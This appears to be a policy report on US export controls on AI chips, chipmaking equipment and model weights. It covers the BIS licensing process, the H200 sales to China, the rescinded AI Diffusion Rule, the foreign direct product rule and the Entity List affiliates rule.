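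The control covers HBM stacks whose memory speed divided by package area exceeds 2 gigabytes a second per square millimeter. For example, an older HBM2 stack that moves 256 gigabytes a second and covers about 92 square millimeters has a density of about 2.8. As with processors, BIS chose density over speed alone because a designer could otherwise use more small, slower stacks at little extra cost. Every HBM stack in production when BIS wrote the rule was over the limit, while ordinary laptop memory is well below it.

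An exception lets American and allied companies send stacks with a score under 3.3 to packaging plants, including those in China, if they keep count of the stacks. In some cases, the plant must return the finished packages so the exporter can compare the number of stacks inside with the number it supplied. If the two differ by more than 1%, the exporter must stop further shipments until it resolves the discrepancy, and must report to BIS if it can't.

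### Chipmaking machines

Controls on chipmaking tools are harder to write because a fabrication plant uses hundreds of them, and most can make old chips as well as new ones. BIS began with a short list in October 2022 and has expanded it since. The December 2024 rule introduced controls on 24 types of equipment and three types of software, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024).

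For each machine, BIS looks for a measurement that separates advanced production from older work.

| Machine | What BIS measures | What the limit is meant to block |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-ultraviolet lithography | Resolution of 45 nanometers or finer; alignment error of 2.4 nanometers or less | Printing advanced chips without extreme ultraviolet light |
| Etching of vertical connections | Holes at least 10 times as deep as they are wide; more than 7 microns of depth a minute; less than 2% variation | Wiring for stacked memory and advanced packages |
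| Etching the back of a wafer | Ability to stop at a precise depth and correct for uneven thickness | Exposing that wiring so that a factory can join the layers |
| Deposition of insulation between wires | Films 6 to 20 nanometers thick, for wires spaced less than 24 nanometers apart | The finest wiring in advanced chips |
| Deposition of memory insulators | Coating holes more than 200 times as deep as they are wide | Future three-dimensional memory |

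The limits on speed and consistency exist because a factory needs to etch millions of nearly identical deep holes, while a laboratory can etch a few slowly. BIS says the connections in advanced packages meet the 10-to-1 limit, but those in older products do not.

Lithography is the most important case. BIS estimates a machine's resolution with a formula:

Resolution = wavelength × 0.25 ÷ numerical aperture

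Numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The best deep-ultraviolet machines print through a thin layer of water, which raises their aperture to 1.35. With light of 193 nanometers, the formula gives 193 × 0.25 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometers, which is within the limit of 45. A machine that prints through air has an aperture of about 0.93 at best, which gives about 52 nanometers and puts it outside the limit. Until October 2023, the formula used a factor of 0.35, which gave 50 nanometers for the water-based machines and put them outside the limit too. BIS brought them under control by lowering the factor to 0.25.

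The alignment limit exists because a factory without extreme ultraviolet machines can still print a fine pattern in several passes, each adding part of the detail, if the passes line up almost perfectly. Extreme ultraviolet machines are controlled regardless of their alignment. The Dutch government's own rules for ASML also matter a great deal.

Equipment makers can also redesign machines to avoid a control based on a badly chosen measurement. In a 2024 rule, BIS removed limits on the pressure inside certain deposition machines because pressure varied from one system to another, and it kept the limits based on performance. The same rule clarified that a software license key has the same classification as the software it unlocks. A supplier that needs an export license to send American chip design software to a Chinese company on the Entity List therefore also needs one to send a renewal key,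 even if the company already has the software installed.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

All these controls mainly targeted China and other countries of concern. In its last week, the Biden administration tried to control where in the world advanced AI could be developed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to send 3A090.a chips to any country, then relaxed that requirement to varying degrees. It also created the first control on AI models themselves. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply.

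| Destination | Advanced AI chips | Unpublished weights of the most advanced models |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies and partners | Generally no license, if the buyer certified that it would follow the conditions | Generally no license, with security measures |
| Most other countries | Licenses likely up to a national cap, then refused | Licenses presumed refused, with an exception for secure storage by companies from the allied group |
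| Macau and Country Group D:5, which includes China | Licenses presumed refused, as before | Licenses presumed refused |

The favored group was the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and 11 other European countries: France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel and India were in the capped group.

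BIS let each capped country receive up to 790 million TPP in total through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS could double that cap if the country's government promised to protect the chips. One customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license as long as the exporter notified BIS.

Companies could exceed the national caps by becoming "validated end users", which required them to meet security requirements and pass a review by several agencies. A validated company from a capped country could have chips equivalent to about 40,000 H100s in any one country at the start of 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027. BIS intended these allowances to stay about 12 months behind the computing clusters that the most advanced models would need.

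American and allied cloud companies could get a single approval to build in most of the world. They could place at most 25% of their total AI computing power in countries outside the United States and the allied group, and at most 7% in any one of those countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

### A license for model weights

The rule's new entry, 4E091, covered a model's weights if developers had used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it and had not published the weights. That threshold is nearly three times the amount for the 400-billion-parameter model in the first section's example, and reaching it would take the same 16,000 chips about six months. The control applied to sending the weights themselves, so customers abroad could still use such a model over the internet.

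BIS used the number of operations performed in training as a proxy for a model's capability. It cited research showing that a model of a given design generally improves with more computing. It also noted that developers set a computing budget before training, so they know in advance whether they will exceed the threshold. BIS acknowledged that better measures might appear.

The presumption of denial was strict because a thief could copy the weights without limit. BIS wrote that a terrorist group with the weights of an advanced model could gain permanent access to everything the model can do. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove safeguards. The rule also applied to foreign developers who trained a model on chips subject to U.S. controls.

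BIS made two large exemptions. The first covered published weights and versions of a published model that someone had trained further, provided the extra training used no more than 25% of the training operations in the model capability test or 2 × 10²⁵ operations, whichever was higher. BIS knew of no published model above 10²⁶ operations and judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being. The second exemption covered any closed model weaker than the best published one, because no one would have reason to steal it.

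The weights control also indirectly restricted some cloud computing rentals to Chinese customers, because BIS presumed they would end in an unlicensed export of controlled weights, as the National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains. Dropping the rule reopened a gap in the controls on these rentals, which the November 2026 rule has since narrowed.

### Objections and rescission

Opponents argued that the rule was too broad and would weaken American companies' position abroad, leaving room for foreign competitors to catch up, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* reports that some prominent American technology companies criticized the rule publicly, while other AI companies supported it. When BIS announced that it would withdraw the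 rule, it cited industry concerns about innovation, market access and damage to diplomacy in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe, according to O'Melveny.

The diplomatic objection is the strongest. The rule put European Union members such as Poland and Portugal in a lower group than their neighbors, and it capped chip sales to countries that were not suspected of anything. The strength of the commercial objection depends on the country. In early 2025, 50,000 H100s was more than most capped countries could have used, but Gulf states planning some of the world's largest data centers would have reached the limit quickly. Those states were also among the buyers most able to pay for alternatives, but it is less clear that a competitor could have supplied them, since Chinese companies could not make enough advanced chips for their own market.

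Supporters also had a serious point, because Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips in countries where no license was required, and a rule limited to China could not easily stop that. The November 2026 controls on Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries address the same problem but cover fewer countries.

The AI Diffusion Rule never operated. In May 2025 Under Secretary Kessler told BIS enforcement staff not to enforce it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. But the rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies could not be sure which parts still applied, because some parts restated earlier BIS guidance.

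The November 2026 rule ended the uncertainty by deleting 4E091, the Commerce Control List entry for the weights of general-purpose AI models, and most of the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster notes that it kept an exception for companies that receive AI chips in order to manufacture products, and kept the worldwide controls on AI chips made abroad with American technology.

### Whether a fixed threshold can last

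Computer controls had this problem long before AI chips. In the 1990s, the United States restricted computer exports based on speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second, and ordinary computers kept reaching the limits. In 1999, Apple used footage of tanks to advertise a desktop computer because it was fast enough to fall under the export restrictions. The government raised the limits repeatedly. Eventually, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced the measure with one that the Wassenaar countries had agreed on in December 2005.

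The old computer limits were meant to separate supercomputers from ordinary computers, so they failed when ordinary computers became fast. The 4,800 limit on AI chips is meant to hold China near a fixed level of chip performance, so it gets stricter as the best chips improve. In 2022, a chip just under the limit was slightly worse than the A100, which was then two years old. The B300 scores 12 times as high as the A100. However, an unchanged limit will also cover more and more ordinary products, as it already does with the best gaming cards.

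A government that wants to keep rivals a certain distance behind, as BIS did with its 12-month allowances, has to raise its limits regularly. BIS wrote some increases into the foundry rule, which raises the ceiling for chips without HBM from 30 billion transistors to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. This schedule gives companies some certainty, but it relies on a guess about how fast the technology will improve.

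Chip designers adapt their products to what the export controls measure. The 2022 test lasted a year, and the H800 passed it without losing any computing power. The 2023 test was much more effective. The H20, designed to pass it, had 85% less computing power than the H100, but the test still did not limit memory speed. A fixed threshold can therefore hold for several years if it measures what buyers need, but that may be difficult to maintain when their needs change, as they did when running models became as important as training them.

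The 10²⁶-operation limit for models would probably have become outdated faster. Developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations in the final training run by using better training methods or by training a small model on a large one's answers.

### Whether weights can be controlled after publication

Export controls cannot recover a model's weights once a developer has published them, because copies are then on computers in many countries. The United States faced a similar problem with encryption software in the 1990s. Programmers spread the code online, and one publisher printed it as a book because books were exempt. The government had dropped most of its encryption controls by 2000.

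The comparison is imperfect because a good programmer could write encryption software from a public description, but a company that knows exactly how an advanced model works still needs thousands of chips to train its own. Unpublished weights are therefore worth protecting, which was rarely true of unpublished encryption code. Their owners already have a strong commercial reason to keep them secret, so a license requirement would mostly add minimum security standards for storing them abroad and a legal barrier to selling them.

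The protection gained by controlling closed model weights depends on how far the best closed model is ahead of the best published one. BIS accepted this when it exempted closed models weaker than the best published model, regardless of who had published it. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model five days after the rule appeared in the Federal Register. If 4E091 had stayed in force, a Chinese developer could have freed American closed models from control by publishing a better one.

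## How a license is decided

To export a chip that exceeds the limits in 3A090, the seller must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a license, and several departments can then object. Officials settle most applications without involving anyone senior. For AI chips going to China, however, President Trump announced the main decision himself, before BIS had written a rule to carry it out, and made a payment to the government a condition.

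### The first 39 days

Suppose an American server maker wants to sell 2,000 of Nvidia's H200 processors to a Chinese internet company. It files an application through the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) online system, describing the chips, everyone who will handle them and what the buyer plans to do with them. BIS has 90 days from registering the application to resolve the case or refer it to the president. *Part 750* of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which covers the processing of applications, sets this timetable. BIS has amended the regulations since Fergusson and colleagues described the process in 2021, but the version in force in March 2026 keeps the same sequence.

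BIS has nine days for the first stage. It checks that the exporter has classified the chips correctly, asks for anything missing, and then either decides the case itself or refers it to other departments. State, Defense and Energy may review any application, though each can tell BIS that it doesn't need to see certain kinds. (The regulations also still list the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which closed in 1999.)

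Each department then has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the law and regulation behind them. If a department makes no recommendation in time, the regulations treat it as having no objection, so it cannot block a sale by ignoring the application. But a department short of chip specialists can miss the deadline and lose its chance to influence the decision, which is one reason the quality of the information BIS sends to reviewers matters.

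Many applications take longer than 90 days because BIS can pause the count. It can do this while it waits for answers from the applicant, while American officials check that the buyer is real and reliable, or while the U.S. government seeks a foreign government's assurance about how the buyer will use the goods. If the buyer or its government prevents the check on the buyer, BIS takes that into account. If BIS misses the deadline, the regulations do not grant the license automatically.

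### When departments disagree

A single dissent sends the case to the Operating Committee, and any department that loses there can appeal.

| Stage | Who decides | Time to decide | Time to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | The chair alone, a Commerce official, after considering the departments' recommendations | 14 days | 5 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote of assistant secretaries from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy | 11 days | 5 days |
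| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote of the four departments' secretaries, with Commerce in the chair | 11 days | 5 days |
| President | The president | No fixed limit | None |

With the nine days for referral and 30 for review, these limits use up the 90 days exactly:

9 + 30 + 14 + 5 + 11 + 5 + 11 + 5 = 90

The regulations set the 14 days as a limit, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Operating Committee (OC)* describes them as an average, so the timing may be looser in practice.

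Commerce has an advantage at the start because the Operating Committee does not vote. Even if Defense, State and Energy all oppose the H200 sale, the chair can approve it, and the approval becomes final unless one of them appeals within five days. After an appeal, Commerce has only one vote in four. But appeals take senior officials' time, because a Senate-confirmed official must sign the first and the head of the department must sign the next two. A department will probably take a large sale of AI chips to its secretary, but not a sale of a few spare parts.

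Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995, sets the membership of the two higher panels. Military and intelligence representatives take part without a vote. Disputes over the Entity List go to the same panels, according to CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces the regulations. If an Entity List case has no majority by the deadline, it moves up a level. The license procedures have no such rule for a 2–2 tie.

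In 2021, House members considered an amendment to change how the Operating Committee makes decisions. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* argued that the amendment would let any one agency's view dominate and could politicize the committee's work. The law firm's clients include exporters, who generally prefer a process without a veto. Still, its concern was reasonable, since each department sees only part of the problem. The opposite risk is that a chair who works for Commerce will favor sales. The right of appeal guards against that only if the other departments use it.

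If BIS intends to refuse a license, it must tell the applicant within five days of deciding. BIS gives the legal basis, as much of the reasoning as security allows, and any changes that would make it reconsider. The server maker could offer to sell fewer chips, for example. The company has 20 days to respond, and the denial becomes final on the 45th day unless BIS changes its mind. The company then has another 45 days to appeal, but the appeal goes to the under secretary who runs BIS. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) exempts most licensing decisions from ordinary court review.

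A license covers only the items, parties and end use in the application. BIS can revoke it without notice, and a false statement in the application voids the license from the day BIS issued it.

### Presumptions, case-by-case review and exceptions

A license review policy is the starting point for officials' decision on an application. Under a presumption of denial, they expect to refuse the license but can approve it if the applicant persuades them that its case is different. Companies rarely spend months on an application they expect to fail, so the presumption also prevents many sales by discouraging companies from applying.

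Case-by-case review starts with no presumption of approval or denial. Officials weigh the buyer, the intended use, the risk that someone will divert the goods, and the effect on American security and industry. They have a lot of freedom, so the outcome is hard to predict from the regulations. Under the same rule, one administration could approve nearly every application and the next could refuse nearly every one.

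A license exception lets an exporter export without applying for a license. The exporter decides for itself that the shipment meets the exception's conditions and keeps records in case BIS asks for them. If it misreads the conditions and the shipment does not qualify, it has exported without a required license. One exception covers low-value shipments of certain items, and another lets an engineer take a work laptop on a foreign trip. The 2023 notification arrangement for weaker AI chips combined features of an exception and a license.

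### The H200 as a test case

Until January 2026, a presumption of denial applied to H200 chip sales to China. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the chip. A licensing dispute normally reaches the president only after three panels have failed to settle it. Because Trump decided first, the departments could still object to a particular buyer but had little room to object to the policy.

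BIS followed on January 13 with the rule that opened case-by-case review to chips under new limits on total processing performance (21,000) and memory bandwidth (6,500 gigabytes a second). The H200 is well under both limits, with a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, including the B300, are too powerful to qualify and still face a presumption of denial.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), an applicant must show that the sale will not reduce the chip production capacity available to American customers. The Chinese buyer must have export compliance procedures, including checks on its own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the product's performance and security. Under Secretary Kessler argued that sales on these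 terms would strengthen the American technology industry.

The rule also limits the total computing power of each chip model sent to China to half of what American customers have received of that model. If Nvidia had supplied 600,000 H200s to American customers, for example, it could send up to 300,000 to China. At the speed assumed in the first section, 300,000 chips could train an AI model the size of Meta's largest Llama 3 in under four days. The cap keeps China's supply of each chip below America's, but it may not restrict exports much when a chip has sold well in the United States.

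Some of the other conditions are also hard to enforce. A laboratory test can confirm that a chip is no faster than its maker claims, but it can't show who will use the chip two years later. To check who is using it, BIS depends on the buyer's own procedures and on inspections in a country whose government may not cooperate.

### What has reached China

BIS has licensed far more H200s than Chinese companies have received. In July 2026, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Exports were just as small with Hong Kong included, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). The number of licensed buyers was growing at the time (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China,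 but shipments remain minimal*, 2026).

Larger deliveries followed that summer. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August, and that a few other Chinese companies were expecting similar shipments. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States allows each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China. ByteDance and Tencent had therefore each received about a tenth of their apparent allowance, and China's own import restrictions account for much of the gap.

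With 10,000 H200s, one company could complete the Llama-sized training run in about 104 days, although the leading developers now work on a much larger scale. Selling 20,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each would bring Nvidia $600 million, only about half of one percent of the $115.8 billion in revenue it reported for the quarter ending in October 2026.

Nvidia forecast no data center revenue from China even after the first shipments, as Stan (2026) noted in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*. Its November forecast for the following quarter again assumed no revenue from data center processors there, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). These forecasts suggest that Nvidia sees no dependable business in China under the present licenses. They don't prove that deliveries have stopped, because a company may leave out sales it can't predict.

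### Paying for permission

The administration had already asked for a share of Nvidia's sales of a weaker chip, the H20. It began requiring a license for the H20 in April 2025, then changed course in July and promised to grant licenses. In August, Trump said that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's MI308 in China. He said he had asked for 20% but Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had negotiated him down.

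Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected the payment, but that the government had published no regulation requiring it. The deal can't have raised much, partly because China discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter ending in October 2025, and 15% of that is about $7.5 million.

The legal objection to the deal starts with the Constitution's ban on taxing exports, which the Supreme Court has applied strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), it struck down a federal tax on insurance for exported goods, even though the tax did not single out exports. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it held that exporters did not owe a harbor charge, because the charge depended on the value of their cargo rather than their use of harbor services. A 15% share of revenue also depends on the value of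 the goods. ECRA separately prohibits fees for submitting, processing or considering a license application.

The government's best reply is that the payments are not a tax, because taxes are compulsory and Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay. But the companies could not lawfully sell the chips without the government's permission. If this kind of consent were enough, a president could tax almost any export by requiring a license for it and then selling the license.

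A court may never rule on the question. Nvidia and AMD would rather give up 15% of the revenue from these sales than lose them, so they have little reason to sue. Anyone else would struggle to show that the payment harmed them.

For the H200, the administration chose a form of charge that is easier to defend. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, but the January rule requires testing in the United States, so the chip has to enter the country before it goes to China. In the same week, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200, exempting chips that stay in American data centers. Tom's Hardware described the result as a mechanism for collecting a 25% fee from exporters. If customs officials valued each chip at $30,000, the tariff on the 20,000 delivered to ByteDance and Tencent would have been $150 million.

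Legally, this tariff is a tax on imports. Congress has the power to impose such taxes and has delegated part of that power to the president. A challenger could argue that the tariff falls mostly on chips bound for China, which pass through the United States only because another rule requires it. Courts would have to decide whether to judge the tariff by its legal form or by its effect.

Even a lawful charge might be bad security policy. A payment in August 2025 did not make the H20 any safer than it was in April, when the government restricted it. Either the chip still warranted restriction, or the government never had a security reason to require a license. The administration says it changed its mind about the chip because it came to believe that selling China older chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. It says it then wanted the public to share in the profits.

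That would explain the reversal, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Once approvals bring in money, officials may find it harder to refuse a license, because each refusal costs the government revenue. The amounts so far are too small to matter to the federal budget, but they would matter more if Chinese companies bought their full allowances. At the same assumed price, 100,000 chips for a single company would bring in $750 million, over three times BIS's budget for 2026.

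The payments also make it harder for Washington to ask other countries for restraint. It has pressed the Netherlands and Japan to give up equipment sales to China for the sake of security, and their governments can fairly ask why an American company may pay for permission to sell there.

### Giving Congress or American buyers a say

Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, wrote the GAIN AI Act, which would have required companies to make advanced AI chips available to American buyers before exporting them to China and other adversaries. The Senate passed it in 2025 as part of the annual defense bill, but negotiators left it out of the final version. Banks's office later said that the January 2026 rule included the bill's core principles. The rule's conditions on American supply resemble the bill's, but BIS can change the rule without asking Congress.

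The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block individual chip sales. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it on December 19, 2025, less than two weeks after the H200 announcement. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported that the bill covered any processor at least as capable as the H20. The administration would have to notify Congress before it approved exporting these chips to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Congress would then have 30 days to block the sale with a joint resolution.

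FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, compares this to the review Congress has had over arms sales since 1976. The comparison shows how weak the power could be. A president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress normally needs two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale the president wants. It has never blocked an arms sale this way. In 2019 it passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Trump vetoed all three. Notification would still let lawmakers learn about a sale before it happened and press the administration to change it.

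The bill has support in both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it in January, according to w.media's *The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances the AI Overwatch Act* (2026). Banks introduced a Senate version in April with Democrat Elizabeth Warren, and FDD Action lists two more senators from each party as original cosponsors. By July it was in the Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

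Negotiators released the combined text of that defense bill on December 8, 2026. It would give Congress power over advanced chip exports, as Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told them it would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. BIS could still license H200s case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

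The Blackwell ban would restrict the administration more than the review power would. A presumption of denial leaves officials free to approve a sale, and the president can tell BIS to drop the presumption, as happened with the H200. Under a statutory ban, BIS could not approve a Blackwell sale even if all four departments and the president wanted it, unless Congress included a waiver. When the bill's text came out, the House expected to vote within days. The Senate would also have to pass the bill, and Trump would have to sign it.

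## How U.S. rules reach foreign-made goods and foreign companies

Suppose a Chinese company in Shanghai designs an AI processor and pays TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to make it in Taiwan. The finished chip contains no American parts. If the chip is powerful enough to fall under 3A090, TSMC still needs a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send it to Shanghai, because TSMC makes its chips with American machines and software.

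BIS can regulate a foreign-made product on either of two grounds. The de minimis rule covers products in which American parts or software make up more than a certain share of the value. The foreign direct product rule covers products made with particular American technology or tools, even if nothing inside them is American.

### American parts in a foreign machine

BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the reach of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), sets the de minimis limit for controlled American content at 25% of a foreign-made product's value for most destinations. *Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) Explained*, a guide for Japanese exporters (Hamamoto, 2026), gives the limit as 10% for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. Controlled content means American parts that would need a license if shipped to the same destination on their own.

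Take a German company that sells a $1 million measuring machine to a Chinese factory. The machine contains $300,000 of American parts, but $100,000 of that is cables and other hardware that needs no license for China. The share that counts is:

($300,000 − $100,000) ÷ $1,000,000 = 20%

The machine is under the limit, so the de minimis rule does not bring it under the EAR. If the company replaces $100,000 of German sensors with controlled American ones, the share rises to 30% and the EAR apply to the whole machine. For a sale to Iran, a 20% share would already exceed the limit.

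The de minimis limit is zero for some sensitive products. Certain lithography machines, for example, fall under the EAR if they contain any controlled American part and the buyer will use them to make advanced chips. BIS makes an exception if the country that first exported the machine has it on its own control list. Japan added such machines to its list in July 2023 and the Netherlands did so in September 2024, so the zero limit no longer applies to those that Nikon ships from Japan or ASML ships from the Netherlands. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule also stops exporters from relying on the de minimis rule for American AI chips inside foreign-made servers if they know that a data center will use them to supply significant computing to Chinese companies.

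### American tools in a foreign factory

A foreign-made item is a "direct product" if its maker produced it directly with specified American technology or software. The foreign direct product rule also covers the output of a factory whose essential equipment is a direct product. BIS has written several versions of the rule, each with its own tests for the type of goods and for the destination or buyer.

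The Shanghai company's chip meets every test in the version for AI chips:

- Its total processing performance is, say, 8,000, well over the limit of 4,800 in 3A090.a.
- TSMC etches and inspects it with machines from Lam Research and KLA, which rely on American technology. One essential machine is enough, and testing equipment counts.
- TSMC knows that the chip is going to China.

The American share of the chip's value is zero, so the de minimis rule would not cover it. Buying machines from Japan wouldn't necessarily free TSMC from U.S. rules, because they can also cover chips made on a Japanese machine if the machine's maker used the specified American technology.

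The rule also covers technology that a company headquartered in China develops for making such a chip, if the technology is a direct product of American design software. The company may therefore need a U.S. license to send its own chip layout to Taiwan.

A product can be subject to the EAR without needing a license. The foreign direct product rule for AI chips has applied to every destination since January 2025, and the November 2026 rule did not change that scope. But TSMC can ordinarily ship an Nvidia processor to a Japanese company in Japan without a license, because BIS requires one only for certain destinations, buyers and uses.

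The two rules give foreign manufacturers different incentives. A company just over the de minimis limit can get under it by replacing a few American parts with European ones. To escape the foreign direct product rule, a chipmaker would have to replace machines throughout its factory, and it would struggle to find substitutes for some steps.

### From Huawei to chipmaking machines

For decades, BIS's foreign direct product rule covered only a narrow range of security-sensitive goods, but in 2020 BIS expanded it to restrict Huawei. After BIS put the company on the Entity List in May 2019, American suppliers needed licenses to sell to it, but TSMC could still make the processors Huawei designed. On May 15, 2020, BIS extended the rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American tools. Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies, so on August 17 BIS extended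 the rule again, to almost any sale of foreign-made goods produced with American tools in which Huawei took part.

The Huawei version covers even goods that are not on the Commerce Control List. In 2023, the hard disk drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei ordinary drives that it had made abroad with equipment that met the production test.

BIS then used the same approach against others. In February 2022 it gathered its direct product rules into one section of the regulations (BIS, 2022), and within weeks it added versions for Russia and Belarus. That October it applied the Huawei "playbook," as Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* calls it, to 28 Chinese organizations involved in advanced computing. It also wrote a version for AI chips that covered all of China, including buyers that were not on a list. A year later BIS extended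 that version to more countries and to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere.

The main versions for chips and computing work as follows. The footnotes are markers that BIS puts beside a company's name on the Entity List.

| Introduced | Buyer or destination | Foreign-made goods covered | Exempt if a Japanese company ships from Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020, expanded that August | Huawei and related companies (Footnote 1) | Almost anything made with the specified technology or tools | No |
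| October 2022 | Chinese advanced computing organizations (Footnote 4) | Almost anything made with the specified technology or tools | No |
| October 2022 | China at first, later worldwide | AI chips and computers that contain them | No |
| October 2022 | Supercomputers in China | Almost anything made with the specified technology or tools | No |
| December 2024 | Companies tied to advanced chip production (Footnote 5) and advanced chip plants in China | Many kinds of chipmaking machine | Yes |
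| December 2024 | China and other countries under a U.S. arms embargo | Specified advanced chipmaking machines | Yes |

The December 2024 versions reach further than the others because a single component can bring a whole machine under the rule. If a Korean etching machine contains one control chip made with American tools, the machine can meet the production test. Modern chipmaking machines contain many chips, and few chip factories work without American tools.

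BIS exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea, from these two versions. The exemption depends on where the machine ships from and where the seller has its headquarters, so a Japanese company that is exempt at home may need a U.S. license to ship the same machine from a warehouse in Malaysia. Hamamoto warns that some exporters wrongly assume Japanese goods are always safe, while others cancel sales that the rules allow.

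### The Entity List and the 50% rule

The committee that controls the Entity List can add a company without a criminal conviction if it has reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that the company has acted against U.S. national security or foreign policy interests or is likely to. Each entry specifies which goods need a license and how BIS will judge applications. A listed company can ask the committee to remove it.

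Listing a company does not normally restrict its subsidiaries. The restrictions do apply to parts of the business that are not legally distinct from it, such as branches, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). A listed company can therefore set up a new subsidiary and order goods through it. An exporter still needs a license if it knows the goods will go on to the listed parent, but BIS may have trouble proving what the exporter knew.

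The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025, closed this gap by extending the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own at least 50%, directly or through other companies. The stakes of different listed parties are added together. If one listed company owns 30% of a chip designer and another owns 25%, their combined 55% means the designer faces the same restrictions as if BIS had listed it. Treasury has long used a similar test for sanctions.

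The Affiliates Rule also extended the footnotes on Entity List entries to businesses that listed companies partly owned. If Entity List companies without a footnote owned 45% of a business and Huawei owned another 5%, the Huawei version of the foreign direct product rule would apply to the whole business. Exporters would have to trace shareholdings through several layers of Chinese companies to find a stake that small.

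The rule was in force for about six weeks. After President Trump met President Xi in South Korea, the United States suspended it for a year in exchange for China suspending its new export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. BIS has since extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, which DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) describes as part of the trade truce. As of December 2026, subsidiaries are again mostly free of their parents' restrictions, but the rule will return in January unless BIS extends the suspension again.

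The United States needed the minerals, so this may have been a sensible trade. But it gave listed companies more than a year to move shares in their subsidiaries to friendly owners and reduce their own stakes below 50% before the rule comes back.

### Americans in Chinese chip plants

An American engineer could help a Chinese chip factory without using any product that BIS can regulate, for example by installing a Japanese machine that contains no American parts and was made without American technology. In October 2022, BIS responded by restricting such help. U.S. citizens and permanent residents, wherever they live, and American companies need a license to supply or service equipment for plants that make advanced chips in China, or to arrange for others to do so. SEMI (2026), the trade association for chip equipment makers, lists this limit on "U.S.-person support" among the first China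 chip controls.

A plant's status depends on what it makes. Logic chips, which do the computing, count as advanced if they have three-dimensional transistors or are made with a 16/14-nanometer or finer process. Separate tests apply to flash memory and to DRAM, the working memory used to build high-bandwidth memory.

One number in the DRAM test can determine whether the rules cover a plant. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined advanced DRAM partly by memory cells smaller than 0.0019 square micrometers, a figure from an industry roadmap. It then found that factories were making equivalent memory with larger cells, so in January 2025 it raised the limit to 0.0026. According to BIS, the change extended the rules to plants that had been free to employ Americans.

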